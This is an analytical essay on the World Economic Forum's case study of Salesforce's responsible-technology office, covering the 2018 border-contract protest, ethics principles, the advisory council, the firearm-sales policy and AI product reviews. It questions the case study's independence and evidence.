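# The World Economic Forum's case study of responsible technology at Salesforce

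## What the case study is, who wrote it and what prompted it

*Responsible Use of Technology: The Salesforce Case Study* is a World Economic Forum white paper about how Salesforce, a large software company, set up an office to handle ethical questions about its technology. The Forum, a Geneva-based organisation that brings together companies, governments and civil society groups, published it on 8 September 2022 in partnership with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California. It is the third in a series with the same main title, after papers on Microsoft (February 2021) and IBM (September 2021).

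Salesforce, founded in 1999, sells software that organisations use to keep records of their customers, answer complaints and decide who gets which advertisement. Government agencies and charities buy it too.

A company like Salesforce faces ethical questions about how its products are designed and about who uses them and for what. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Salesforce launched Vaccine Cloud, which helped public health agencies distribute vaccines. Rob Katz of Salesforce's ethics staff warned that an agency taking sign-ups only online and only in English would risk shutting out people who lacked a smartphone or did not speak English. Designers can do something about that problem. But a recruiting program may work as intended and still trouble its designers because of who is recruiting and for what. The dispute behind the white paper was about a customer, the US border agency.

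The study came out of the Forum's Responsible Use of Technology project, which dates from 2018. Its stated purpose is to give company leaders practical tools for training employees to think about responsible technology, for organising a company so that people in it behave more ethically, and for designing more responsible products. Besides the case studies, the Forum surveyed 99 of its members and partners about their ethical cultures and held workshops where technology companies presented their programmes. It also published a framework in 2019 and, in December 2020, a paper on organisational change, *Ethics by Design* (2020). (Salesforce uses the same phrase for its own product-design team and method.)

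According to Salesforce, the project's first members thought that many organisations already had principles for ethical technology but did not know how to apply them. The case studies were meant to help with that. Daniel Lim, a Salesforce employee who led the project in its second year, said the group started writing them "to highlight organizations that were doing something substantive". In the Salesforce paper's foreword, the Forum and the Markkula Center invite other companies that want to share their stories to join the series. The series therefore covers companies that the project already thought well of and that agreed to take part. It can show how a company arranged its ethics work, but not whether that arrangement works better than another, because it includes no company that tried the same thing and failed.

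### Who wrote it, and from what

The paper has four lead authors. Brian Green directed technology ethics at the Markkula Center, and Emily Ratté was a project specialist at the Forum. The other two, Rayce Smallwood and Christina Zhang, worked on Salesforce's Ethical and Inclusive Products team, whose work is the paper's subject. The paper also quotes Zhang on the early days of "a small, scrappy team" with a mandate from the chief executive.

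Salesforce was involved in the project from the beginning. In November 2018 Salesforce and the Forum hosted a meeting of more than 40 people from business, government, universities and non-profit groups at the Forum's centre in San Francisco. According to Salesforce, the meeting included four hours of discussion and three working groups. Green attended. The project grew out of that meeting, with Microsoft, Deloitte, Workday, the United Nations and the Markkula Center among the participants. Salesforce then lent the Forum two full-time employees to lead the project and paid their salaries. Paula Goldman, the head of Salesforce's ethics office, joined the steering committee.

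Lim was one of the employees on loan to the Forum. While there, he and Green wrote its public summaries of the IBM study (*3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, 2021) and the Microsoft study. The Salesforce paper's acknowledgements list him as a senior director at Salesforce, so it is unclear who was running the project while Green, Ratté, Smallwood and Zhang were writing.

The white paper discloses the two employees on loan and the steering committee seat, but only some 20 pages in, as proof of Salesforce's commitment to the cause. It never discusses the arrangement as a conflict of interest. The arrangement plainly is one, because Salesforce helped to found the project, paid the people who led it, became the subject of one of its studies and supplied half of that study's lead authors.

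The paper is based on "collaboration with Salesforce employees and an examination of many of their ethics resources". Its authors do not say how many employees they spoke to, how they chose them or which documents they read, and they mention no interviews with customers, former employees or critics. They thank eight people, seven of them from outside Salesforce, without saying what each one did. The 41 endnotes give a better idea of the evidence. Roughly two thirds lead to Salesforce's own pages, reports or events, and only two lead to news reports, both about employee protests in 2018.

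According to the disclaimer, the findings come from "a collaborative process facilitated and endorsed by the World Economic Forum" and do not necessarily represent the Forum's views. Such wording is common in institutional publishing, and it would be a mistake to read it as an admission. Still, the paper is most fairly described as a company's account of itself, which two outside institutions helped to write and put their names to. It is a decent source for job titles, dates and the order in which Salesforce did things, but a reader would want independent evidence of whether any of it prevented harm.

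### The letter of June 2018

In the early summer of 2018, the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" policy was separating children from their parents at the border with Mexico. Salesforce staff had recently learned that US Customs and Border Protection, which helped enforce immigration policy there, was using three of their company's products to recruit and to "manage border activities", according to a Bloomberg story reposted by Philanthropy New York as *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency* (2018). More than 650 of them signed an open letter to Marc Benioff, the chief executive. Meyer (2018) reported in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* that the contracts covered human resources software and tools for border activities and for dealing with the public.

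The signatories asked Salesforce to re-examine its contract with the agency and to speak out against the agency's practices. They appealed to equality, one of the company's declared core values, and argued that the contract risked making them "complicit in the inhumane treatment of vulnerable people", in a passage that Gizmodo quoted. Emily Witt, who helped to write the letter, recalled for the white paper that she had also asked the company to look at how all its products were used. She and her co-authors, as designers and researchers, believed that a technology's design influences its use, so they called for changes to product development as well as rules on what customers may do. Witt is the only signatory the white paper names, and she was still writing for Salesforce's blog in late 2020.

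Within days, Benioff refused to reconsider the contract. In a memo to staff on 27 June, which Fortune (2018) reported, he called the separation of families immoral and said he had given money to legal groups helping the families and had written to the White House, but he argued that Salesforce's software had no part in the policy. A company spokeswoman had already made much the same argument to Bloomberg.

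Benioff and the employees largely agreed about the border policy but disagreed about how far a supplier is responsible for what its customer does. For Benioff, that depended on whether the product serves the particular wrong, and recruiting software does not separate families. The employees thought that a company that helps an agency run shares some responsibility for what the agency does. Both views have awkward consequences. Benioff's would excuse almost any supplier of general office software, whoever the customer was, while the employees' is hard to limit without including every vendor the agency had, even its paper supplier. The signatories had a partial reply, since tools for managing border activities are much more directly involved in the agency's work at the border than paper is.

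After the refusal, more than 20 organisations that used Salesforce, including Greenpeace, published their own letter on 17 July telling Benioff to drop the contract. One of the signatories announced the letter in Fight for the Future's *"Drop the contract!"* (2018). That week RAICES, a Texas group working to reunite migrant families, turned down a $250,000 gift from the company, as Bach (2018) reported in *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation*.

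Also in July, Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. According to the white paper, he did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole", endlessly ruling on disputes as they surfaced across the business. He reasoned that a central office could spot problems early and give employees a regular way to raise them. Benioff placed the office within the Office of Equality, under the chief equality officer, Tony Prophet, who had direct access to him. Prophet's job was to make sure that Salesforce's technology helped society and upheld human rights. In December Salesforce (2018) announced that Goldman would take over as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer.

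There are good reasons for this approach. A company with customers in every industry cannot sensibly decide each hard case by counting signatures, and a general rule treats similar customers alike. But the office addressed only the general part of the letter. Salesforce kept the contract, and CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"* remarked that some people might be offended to hear Benioff speak of humane technology while his company refused to cut ties with the agency.

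The white paper omits this half of the story. It quotes the employees' request, calls the letter the "catalyst" for the office and goes straight to Benioff's decision, without mentioning his memo, the customers' letter or the returned donation. Someone who read nothing else could easily conclude that Benioff had granted what the employees asked for. Principia Advisory, the ethics consultancy that helped Salesforce draft its guiding principles, goes a little further. Its *Pioneering technology, responsibly* says that Benioff saw a chance "not only to take action on this particular issue" but to set up a senior office as well, though it doesn't say what the action was. This account does little to corroborate the white paper, since Salesforce was Principia's client and the two texts share whole phrases.

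### How Microsoft and IBM compare

In their introduction, the lead authors say that the series does not present its subjects as paragons, because "it was a stumble that led each company towards further growth". Microsoft is a good example. In 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users manipulated into posting abusive remarks. Microsoft apologised publicly, and the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) traces the company's 2018 responsible AI principles to that episode.

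IBM fits less well, because the Forum's summary of that study mentions no setback. It starts in 2015, when Francesca Rossi joined IBM to work on AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to explore the subject. The most likely setback is in facial recognition. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) describes a 2018 test of commercial systems in which IBM's had the widest gap, with results 34.4% less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of the IBM study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, credits the company with rethinking that technology and trying to learn from past mistakes (she declares that she was working with Rossi's team at the time). But Rossi's group had existed for about three years by 2018, so the failure may have pushed IBM further along but did not start the work.

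All three companies created councils, which the lead authors present as a common trend, but the councils have different powers. IBM describes its AI Ethics Board as part of a central review and decision process. Microsoft's Aether committee advised on AI ethics, and according to notes published with *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide*, its reviews of sensitive uses led the company to decline some customer engagements and limit others. Salesforce's Ethical Use Advisory Council, which includes employees, executives and outside experts, only advises. The ethics office takes the council's recommendations to the chief executives, who decide.

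The other trend the lead authors report is that employees press from below by bringing risks to light, and executives provide the money and authority to deal with them. This is true of all three companies, but "grassroots" covers very different things. At IBM it meant colleagues whom Rossi had convened and, later, a network of volunteers. In the Forum's summary of the Microsoft study, it means employees who saw Tay as a chance to learn. BloombergQuint's report on the Salesforce letter noted that Microsoft's staff were protesting too, over a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but the summary omits this.

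The Salesforce study is the only one in which the Forum shows employees openly opposing their own management over a named customer. Kathy Baxter, in the AI research team, had already been working on ethics at the company since 2016 when the employees protested.

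## Building the ethical AI practice and giving it authority

Baxter came to AI ethics from user research. She had worked at Oracle, eBay and Google, studying how people use software, before she joined Salesforce in 2015. At first she raised ethical problems at Salesforce on top of her ordinary job. According to The Female Quotient's short profile *Kathy Baxter*, she worried in 2016 that people would manipulate Salesforce's new chatbots into producing harmful content, as users did with Microsoft's Tay that year.

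### From side project to full-time job

The World Economic Forum white paper places the beginnings of Baxter's practice inside the AI research team in 2016. But in Salesforce's *Creating the World We Want* (2019), an article that grew out of a conference talk, Baxter writes that she first worked on Service Cloud, the company's customer service product, and in the wider user experience team. Colleagues in both groups began repeating her arguments in meetings unprompted, and other teams then invited her to speak and advise. She seems to have joined AI research only in 2018, when ethics became her full-time job. So for about two years, the practice was largely Baxter, who had another job title, and some sympathetic colleagues.

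Baxter got the full-time post by writing its job description and sending it to Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, who took it to Benioff. Six days later she was on Socher's team, she told Business Insider in *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019), but Socher had already been bringing her into conversations with Benioff. In *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, her 2021 guide for other companies, Baxter warns that winning such a role can take a year or more of building trust with leaders.

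Much of the advice in her 2019 article is about getting things done without a budget. She tells newcomers to argue from values their company has already published, borrow other people's checklists and, above all, use existing processes. Salesforce's engineers build software in short cycles, with one set of criteria for whether a team is ready to start and another for whether it has finished. A group of them added questions about ethical use to both sets. This cost almost nothing and meant the questions came up in every cycle, though a busy team can answer them without much thought.

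The white paper cites this article and twice borrows its phrase about finding "like-minded souls", but it leaves out Socher, the job pitch and the article's final advice to prepare for a bumpy ride. Baxter warns that nobody will object to ethics, but that colleagues will nod and then respond with "radio silence" because every team is short of people and money. This is probably the most useful thing she says for a company hoping to copy Salesforce, and it explains why she needed a senior ally who could go straight to the chief executive.

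### Five principles and a business case

The office that Benioff announced in July 2018, after the employees' letter, had a broader scope than Baxter's work. It had to decide what customers could do with any Salesforce product, with or without AI. The company's core values gave little help with that, since a value like "customer success" is hard to apply when deciding whether to refuse a customer. A few members of the Office of Equality and the consultants from Principia therefore set out to write principles specifically about ethics.

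They drew up a shortlist from international human rights texts, including the two UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Salesforce then sent a survey to all of its roughly 30,000 employees and asked them to rank the candidates. Five principles resulted:

- **Human rights:** the direct use of Salesforce's technologies should uphold equal and inalienable protections.
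- **Privacy:** product design should help customers protect people's data.
- **Safety:** the company should protect people from direct harm caused by its technology.
- **Honesty:** nobody should knowingly use Salesforce's products to spread conspiracy theories or disinformation.
- **Inclusion:** people should have equal access to technology.

Surveying the staff made sense after a summer of protest, but the white paper doesn't give the number who replied or say which principles were not chosen. Its timeline also dates the principles to August 2018 and the survey to October, so employees may have been reordering a list that was already mostly settled. Ranking principles by survey is also hard to square with human rights covenants, under which rights apply whether or not they are popular.

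The wording of the principles probably matters more than their ranking. Both the human rights principle and the safety principle depend on the word "direct", which is close to Benioff's position in June, when he argued that Salesforce's software had no part in separating families. An employee who wanted to reopen the border contract under these principles would first have had to show that the harm was direct. Principia Advisory reports that applying the principles to current business decisions helped to establish a framework for later ones. That is a sensible way to test a principle, but the firm doesn't name the decisions.

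Salesforce also wanted to know what the public thought. In October 2018 its research arm surveyed 2,401 US consumers and published the results as Salesforce's *Ethical Leadership and Business*. The white paper quotes three of them:

- 93% said companies have a responsibility to look beyond profit and benefit society.
- 72% wanted their employers to advocate for human rights.
- 69% wanted the companies they buy from to do so.

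The white paper treats this as a "clear business case", but its account of the survey is a bit careless. It calls the survey third-party, although only the panel of respondents came from outside. It also gives the 72% as a share of all respondents, whereas Salesforce reported it as a share of the workforce, and only 55% of the sample had a job.

Answers like these show that very few Americans will tell a pollster that companies should care only about profit, which is useful to know when defending an ethics budget. They don't show what anyone would give up. In the same survey, 69% said they would spend more money with an ethical company and 75% would consider not buying from an unethical one, but saying so committed them to nothing, and the published questions mention no price or rival product. The respondents also weren't Salesforce's customers, who are mostly organisations. The customers'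 letter to Benioff that July was much better evidence of a commercial risk, because its signatories were using the product. Benioff had announced the office three months before the survey, so the figures cannot have prompted his decision, though they may have helped to justify it.

### A chief officer, and a move to the product organisation

Paula Goldman came from Omidyar Network, an investment firm started by eBay's founder, where she ran a lab on technology and society. She had been one of the first outside members of the Ethical Use Advisory Council, so Tony Prophet had already worked with her when he became her boss. She started on 7 January 2019 as a vice-president, according to Salesforce. MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer* said the border contract was likely to come up.

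Goldman's first task was to build a team, so she had to find out who at Salesforce was already working on ethics. The policy staff were in the Office of Equality, Baxter's group was in AI research, and the accessibility specialists, who make products usable for people with disabilities, were in user experience. By 2021 Goldman led all of them, along with the Ethics by Design staff, as a single Ethical and Inclusive Products team inside the product organisation. Baxter's group and the accessibility specialists were already on the product side of the company, so the main change was that the ethics office moved there too.

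The stated reason was to influence product policy, design and development more directly. An equality office can write rules for customers but can't easily change a product's default settings. Direct influence over the product matters more at Salesforce than at many companies. Baxter told Business Insider that Salesforce cannot see its customers' data or models, so if a customer uses them irresponsibly "there's no way for us to know". Much of the protection therefore has to be built into the product before customers get it, and ethics staff who work alongside the designers can hear about a feature while it is still easy to change.

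The risk is that a product organisation exists to ship products. Baxter writes in her 2021 guide that people in these roles should not be evaluated on launches or revenue, or penalised for trying to stop a launch, because "independence is required for honesty and integrity". The white paper describes no such protection. It doesn't state how Salesforce evaluates its ethics staff, or whom Goldman reported to after the move, whereas under Prophet she had been one step from Benioff. The move probably helped the team improve products but weakened its position to argue that Salesforce should not sell one.

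Goldman's present job combines the two roles even more closely. The website for her book about using AI at work, *Manage the Machine* (2026), and her UN Global Compact speaker page, *Paula Goldman*, both list her as Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer and executive vice-president of product. Baxter is still at Salesforce too. Her World Economic Forum profile, *Kathy Baxter*, lists her as vice-president and principal architect for responsible AI and technology.

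### Turning ethics into goals

Goldman's team still had to get product managers to act. Its main tool is the V2MOM, a planning document that sets out a vision, values, methods, obstacles and measures. (Baxter had written one to pitch her own job.) The company, every team and every employee has one, and everyone at Salesforce can read them all. The company's V2MOM ranks its priorities, and teams and employees base their own priorities on it. According to the white paper, ethics and inclusion had been part of the company's top goal for several years.

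With that backing, the ethics staff go to product leaders and suggest goals for their teams. One sample goal is to publish a model card, a short public document on what an AI model does and where it works well, by the model's general release. Another is to ask the ethical AI team to test how well a model performs for different groups, such as by gender, age or location, and to commit to mitigating any risks found.

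Anyone can check the first goal by seeing whether the card exists. The second goal is more demanding but vaguer, because it doesn't limit how much worse a model may perform for one group than for another. A manager could meet both and still release a model that works badly for some people. Product leaders also seem free to say no, since the case study describes "influencing" them and never mentions requiring anything of them.

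Every quarter, the ethics office reviews progress on its ethical use and accessibility commitments with the executive leadership team and meets the board's Privacy and Ethical Use Committee. The board committee is more important for independence because directors can question the executives who run the products. But the white paper gives no results from these meetings, so an outsider can't tell how many teams adopted such goals or met them. Salesforce now lists a Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee of the board among its AI governance bodies. The name no longer includes "ethical use", though the committee may well have the same duties.

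### Baxter's four stages

Baxter's 2021 guide divides this kind of work into four stages. She developed them with Yoav Schlesinger, a colleague in the ethical AI practice, from their own experience and conversations with counterparts at other large US technology companies. The white paper does not mention this model, but most of the steps it describes fit into one of the four stages.

| Stage | What Baxter expects | Steps at Salesforce |
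|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Individuals ask "should we do this?", give informal talks and review projects for willing teams | Baxter's talks and advice from 2016 |
| Organized and repeatable | Executives back the work; the company agrees on principles, forms a team and trains staff | Baxter's full-time post, the five principles, the consumer survey, Goldman's appointment |
| Managed and sustainable | Ethics enters at the start of development; managers require documents such as model cards; staff track metrics | V2MOM goals, quarterly reports to executives and the board committee |
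| Optimized and innovative | Ethics, privacy, accessibility and legal staff work together throughout; poor results can block a launch | The 2021 merger of teams, in part |

The good fit in the first two rows is expected, since Baxter based the model partly on Salesforce. The fit is weaker in the later rows. At the third stage, she wants companies to measure how their AI affects customers and society after release, because lab tests only approximate real use. The sample V2MOM goals, however, mostly track whether a team has completed a task.

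At the fourth stage, Baxter wants companies to keep a log of "ethical debt", meaning unfixed ethical problems from earlier releases, and to set aside engineers' time to fix them. She also wants products to reach minimum scores before launch, but cautions against relying on one or two numbers, which people can manipulate. She expects a company may need "a few painful cases" of blocked launches before its teams start bringing in the ethics staff early. The white paper reports no launch that Salesforce's ethics staff delayed or stopped.

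## Reviewing customers' uses and the company's own products

Salesforce's ethics office has one procedure for writing rules on what customers may do with the company's products and another for checking the products themselves for possible harm. The rules came first because the first questions the office received were about customers.

### From a complaint to a contract rule

A case starts when the ethics staff spot a problem in their own research or an employee raises one. According to the World Economic Forum white paper, employees can write to an email address, post in a Slack channel, ask for a one-to-one consultation or use EthicsPoint, a confidential portal shared with the legal team. The policy staff check whether an existing rule or another team already covers the problem. They rank cases by the scale and intensity of the possible harm, and if there is no precedent they investigate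 by asking five questions:

- How directly does the use of Salesforce's technology lead to harm?
- How strongly does it conflict with the company's values and principles?
- How much would the proposed action do to resolve or reduce the harm?
- What legal and political issues does it raise around the world?
- What are other leading technology companies doing about it?

Several of these questions can give Salesforce a reason not to act. If the customer could buy the same software from a rival, refusing to sell it does little good, and if no competitor has acted, Salesforce would be the first. A commercial company will want to know both. But the white paper doesn't explain how the staff weigh one answer against another, for instance whether a serious conflict with the company's values can justify acting even when its link to the harm is indirect.

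The staff also do research, which may include focus groups, interviews and "listening sessions" where people can air their concerns without interruption. They consult advocacy groups, outside experts and people the decision would affect. They then take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council. The subcommittee usually needs several meetings, with more research in between, to reach a consensus. If executives approve the result, the ethics staff work with the sales, legal and government affairs teams to write it into the acceptable use policy and tell the customers it may affect. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes much the same process in eight steps, the last of which is to keep revising the policy.

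Reviews always result in a rule about a kind of use, because Salesforce deliberately avoids deciding customer by customer. This procedure applies Benioff's answer to "whack-a-mole." An employee who objects to a particular contract, as the signatories did in 2018, can therefore at best get a general rule that covers it.

### The council

The Ethical Use Advisory Council has existed since 2018. Its internal members are executives and front-line employees from different parts of the company. Salesforce also invites outside experts to join, including human rights advocates, AI ethics researchers, academics and leaders of non-governmental organisations. The full council meets every quarter, and smaller groups meet more often to discuss urgent or specialised subjects.

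Salesforce pays the outside experts and the employees below vice-president level for their time. According to the white paper, which doesn't give the amount, the company has made clear that the money should not stop them from holding it to account. Paying them is fair, since otherwise only people with a generous employer could afford to take part. But Salesforce also chooses the outside members, and its own reassurance does little to protect their independence.

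The council can only advise, which matters more than the pay. The ethics staff also decide which subjects are urgent enough to bring to it. The white paper describes no duty to publish the council's advice or explain why it wasn't followed, so an outsider can't tell how often the executives have overruled the council.

Salesforce has since added an AI Trust Council of executives from security, engineering, legal, ethics and other departments to "align and speed up" decisions on AI products. According to Salesforce, that council met every two weeks in 2025, while the advisory council still met quarterly. The advisory council's outside experts therefore have a say in general policy but probably meet too rarely to influence most individual products.

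### The ban on selling certain guns

The white paper gives one example of a rule that came out of this process, a ban on online sales of assault weapons to individuals, but doesn't date the ban. Fox Business' *Salesforce says some firearms can no longer be sold using company software* puts the change in April 2019 and credits The Washington Post with first reporting it at the end of May. Salesforce did not answer when asked for the exact date, according to Gizmodo's *Salesforce Bars Companies From Using Its Software to Sell Military-Style Firearms*.

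The banned goods include automatic firearms, guns without serial numbers, 3D-printed guns and semi-automatic firearms with a fixed magazine that holds more than ten rounds. A semi-automatic with a detachable magazine is banned only if it has one of several other features, such as a folding stock or a grenade launcher. The policy also bans some parts, including large magazines and silencers. A shop can still sell an ordinary bolt-action hunting rifle, and a manufacturer can still supply the police because the policy covers only sales to "private citizens".

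The white paper doesn't give the company's answers to the five questions in this case, but news reports suggest some of them. Salesforce's e-commerce software is far more directly involved in a shop's rifle sales than its recruiting software was in the separation of families. Salesforce also wouldn't have been the first to act, because Shopify, which provides online stores, had banned some semi-automatic and 3D-printed guns the previous August, as reported in Fortune's *Shopify Bans the Sale of Some Semi-Automatic Firearms and 3D-Printed Guns* (2018). A Salesforce spokesperson said the company had reviewed similar policies in the industry.

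The rule's effectiveness is harder to judge. It applied to new customers, and to a small number of existing ones when their contracts ran out. The large retailer Camping World was spending $1 million a year on Salesforce's software, and switching suppliers could have cost it twice that, according to SFist's *Salesforce Drops Customers Selling Automatic Weapons* (2019). A cost like that might persuade a retailer to drop a few products, but one that earned enough from the guns could pay it and keep selling them.

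In the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce restricts services to gun vendors*, gun industry spokesman Mark Oliva objected that companies were trying to "choke off" a constitutional right by making business difficult. The objection has some force, since these products were often legal and Salesforce is a large supplier that nobody elected, but it is weaker because retailers could use other suppliers.

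Salesforce has since widened the rule. In 2019 customers could not use its services to "transact online sales" of the listed goods, according to the text in Futurum Group's *Salesforce Takes a Very Public Stand Against Guns*. By July 2025, under Salesforce's *Acceptable Use and External-Facing Services Policy* (2025), customers could not use them to "commercially advertise or sell" the goods. A dealer who sells only over the counter now seems to break the rule by promoting a listed rifle in an email sent through Salesforce.

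The 2025 policy also bars customers from using the services to directly manage private, for-profit prisons or detention centres in the United States as their primary operator. This is the rule most closely related to the border dispute. The definition includes places that hold people awaiting an administrative hearing, so the rule would cover a company running an immigration detention centre for profit, but not a government agency running one itself.

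Salesforce's other examples are weaker evidence that the process works. Its 2025 impact report presents the decision not to develop facial recognition as a case study in ethical use policy, but the company made that decision in 2017, before it had an ethics office.

### Looking for harm before launch

The Ethics by Design team deals with products that cause harm even when customers use them as intended, a problem that contract rules can't fix. Product teams can submit a feature for its review, and the ethics staff suggest this as one goal for a team's V2MOM. To set priorities, the staff ask how much harm could occur, how soon, to whom and what anyone could do about it. They also write principles for particular products with the people who build them.

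The best-documented part of this work is a workshop called Build with Intention. People from product management, engineering, research and design imagine what unintended effects a product might have, then write a plan for dealing with the risks before launch. Salesforce adapted the method from Consequence Scanning, a framework by the British think tank Doteveryone, and published its own version as a free toolkit in November 2021.

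The toolkit's questions cover data protection, the people a product affects, bias, accessibility and misuse. Some are broad ("Who is impacted by your product?") and others are about a specific risk, such as harm to marginalised groups. A team building the vaccine sign-up system, for example, might have noticed while answering them that an online form in English would exclude people. But a workshop can only identify problems that its participants think of, and the white paper doesn't report how many teams held one or what they changed afterwards.

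Testing a model by subgroup, another of the suggested V2MOM goals, depends less on imagination. It is worth doing because an average can hide a large difference. In this invented example, a model makes a prediction about 1,000 people from two groups:

| Group | People | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger group | 800 | 736 | 64 | 92% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 164 | 36 | 82% |
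| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The error rate is 18% in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one, so a member of the smaller group is more than twice as likely to get a wrong result. A team that looked only at the bottom row would miss this difference, because that row gives only the overall accuracy of 90%. The team could also miss a decline. If accuracy rose by one point in the larger group and fell by four in the smaller, the model would still be right for 900 people.

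The test needs enough people in each group. With 200 people, chance could move the 82% by about five points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. With 20 people, it could move the figure by about 17 points, and the team would learn very little. Someone also has to know who belongs to which group, and companies often have good privacy reasons not to collect that information.

### Model cards, warnings and the word "master"

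Salesforce publishes some of what it learns about a model in a model card, which the white paper likens to a nutrition label. According to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, the cards now cover the company's own predictive, generative and agentic models (agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence). They list intended uses, known limitations, performance and environmental impact. This helps customers who read the cards and know how to use the information. Salesforce's products also send prompts to other companies' language models, which its cards don't cover.

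Another feature, Einstein Content Selection, helps marketers choose what to show each person. (Einstein is Salesforce's brand name for its AI.) As marketers work, it flags data fields that could contribute to bias, such as age, race, gender or ZIP code. The flag is one way Salesforce applied its principles for trusted marketing, which grew out of a meeting between marketers and consumers. Emily Witt, who had helped write the 2018 letter, set out those principles on the company's blog.

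Many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so a person's ZIP code often gives a fair indication of their race. Suppose a bank removes race from its data and uses a model to select who sees an offer for a cheap loan. If people in mostly white areas responded more often in the past, the model may learn to favour those ZIP codes, and Black customers will still see the offer less often.

The white paper describes a flag that highlights such fields but doesn't mention a block, so the marketer can apparently read the warning and continue. One reason to allow this is that a shop needs to know who lives near its new branch. But it leaves the decision to the marketer, whose job is to get more people to respond.

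The white paper gives the most detail about a project to replace offensive technical terms. The ethics staff worked with Salesforce's groups for Black and Latino employees and with outside experts to find the terms and choose replacements. "Blackout" became "reduced availability". "Master", which many people associate with slavery, needed a decision tree because programmers use it in several senses. A "master server" became a "leading server" and a "master branch" of code a "primary branch", but "master of disguise" could stay because it refers to skill. Salesforce then corrected thousands of instances, using one tool that assigned engineers terms to replace and another that prompted writers to choose a different word.

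This is a well-run project with a clear task and a countable result, which also made it easier than most of the office's work. The white paper recommends such projects as a practical early goal. A company that copied only this part of the programme would improve its terminology without changing its products.

### The Trusted AI Review

Salesforce now puts its AI products through a Trusted AI Review, which is much more formal than anything in the white paper. A product team answers questions about what it is building, and the ethics office scores the answers to find the riskiest projects. A product manager from the office then works with the team to list what could go wrong.

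The reviewers judge each risk twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) calls these the inherent and the residual risk. Comparing the two shows how much the product depends on its safeguards. For example, a feature whose risk is low only because a person checks every output becomes dangerous if people stop checking.

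Engineers receive the unresolved problems as "bugs" in the same system they use for security faults. Each has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and according to Salesforce, a serious one can delay or block a launch. This is a real improvement on the 2022 procedures. It gives the ethics staff, at least on paper, a power that Baxter placed in the last of her four stages.

The 2025 impact report describes two reviews. One concerned a feature that summarises a student's records for a university adviser with little time to prepare for a meeting. The reviewers worried that it might repeat prejudices in earlier advisers' notes or invent facts, and that a student could lose an opportunity as a result. The safeguards include instructing the model to avoid assumptions based on demographics and letting advisers edit a summary before saving it. Salesforce tested the feature for bias and approved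 it, although the reviewers suggested further tests. The remaining risk depends heavily on the adviser, who uses the summary because there is no time to read the file.

The other review looked at an AI agent that emails potential customers. By default, the agent sends its emails in delayed batches so that a sales manager can read them first. The reviewers found that this wasn't enough, because the system stored each email in a separate customer record and managers couldn't easily see what the agent was doing overall. Salesforce was still developing dashboards to solve this problem when it published the report. The dashboards are the clearest sign in either case that a review changed a product, since the report doesn't specify which of the other safeguards the product teams had already planned. The company's summary of the 2026 edition, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, presents new cases from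 its public sector and education products as reviews that directly shaped product decisions.

Salesforce says that in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 January 2026, it reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 capabilities for customers before deployment. By then, it had automated the first sorting of cases, and it expected product teams to attest before deployment that they had met its standards. Only the riskier cases get a closer look from the ethics office, and the totals don't separate those from the rest or show how many reviews led to a change or a delay. The accountants Ernst & Young checked some of the environmental and employee data in the report that gives these figures, but did not check the AI reviews.

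The company's 2025 filing for the G7 reports some results. By September 2024, Salesforce had carried out 21 red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, two of them with outside testers. Testing before launch cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in one marketing feature. In work with a partner company, biased outputs fell from 69% to 4%. These figures are more informative than a count of reviews because they describe what the products did. But Salesforce doesn't name the products or describe the test questions. All its testing also takes place inside the company before launch, so the results may not hold once customers use their own data.

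### What customers may do with AI

Salesforce published a separate policy on customers' use of AI in August 2023. The August 2025 version, Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), requires a human to make the final decision when AI contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It forbids automated decision-making for payday loans even with a human in charge. Customers must also tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, unless a human is involved.

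The policy also bans "explicitly predicting" someone's race, religion or other protected characteristics. This ban would probably not apply to the bank in the loan example, because the bank isn't explicitly using its model to predict anyone's race, so the flag on the ZIP code field would be the more relevant protection.

The rule on professional advice bars customers from using AI to generate individualised advice that a licensed professional normally gives, such as legal or financial advice. They also may not use it to give a consumer individualised medical advice, treatment or a diagnosis. A bank could therefore use a chatbot to explain how a pension works, but not to advise a particular customer to move her savings into one. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as summarising a file, provided that a qualified person reviews the output.

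Salesforce's 2026 summary describes the rule slightly differently, as a ban on giving such advice directly to end users "without qualified professional review and approval". Under that wording, an AI system could draft the advice if a lawyer or doctor approved it, whereas the 2025 text seems to allow AI to help only with supporting work. If the contract now matches the summary, Salesforce has loosened the rule, and much depends on how carefully a busy professional reads the draft.

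## What outside readers made of it, and how the account has held up

Some of the published responses to the white paper came from people involved in it. The four lead authors summarised it in an article, *3 lessons in tech ethics from a tech giant*. DataEthics4All issued a press release about it, but the organisation's president, Shilpi Agarwal, is one of the eight people the paper thanks. A Wharton podcast with Paula Goldman links to the paper as further reading, which is an outside use but not an assessment.

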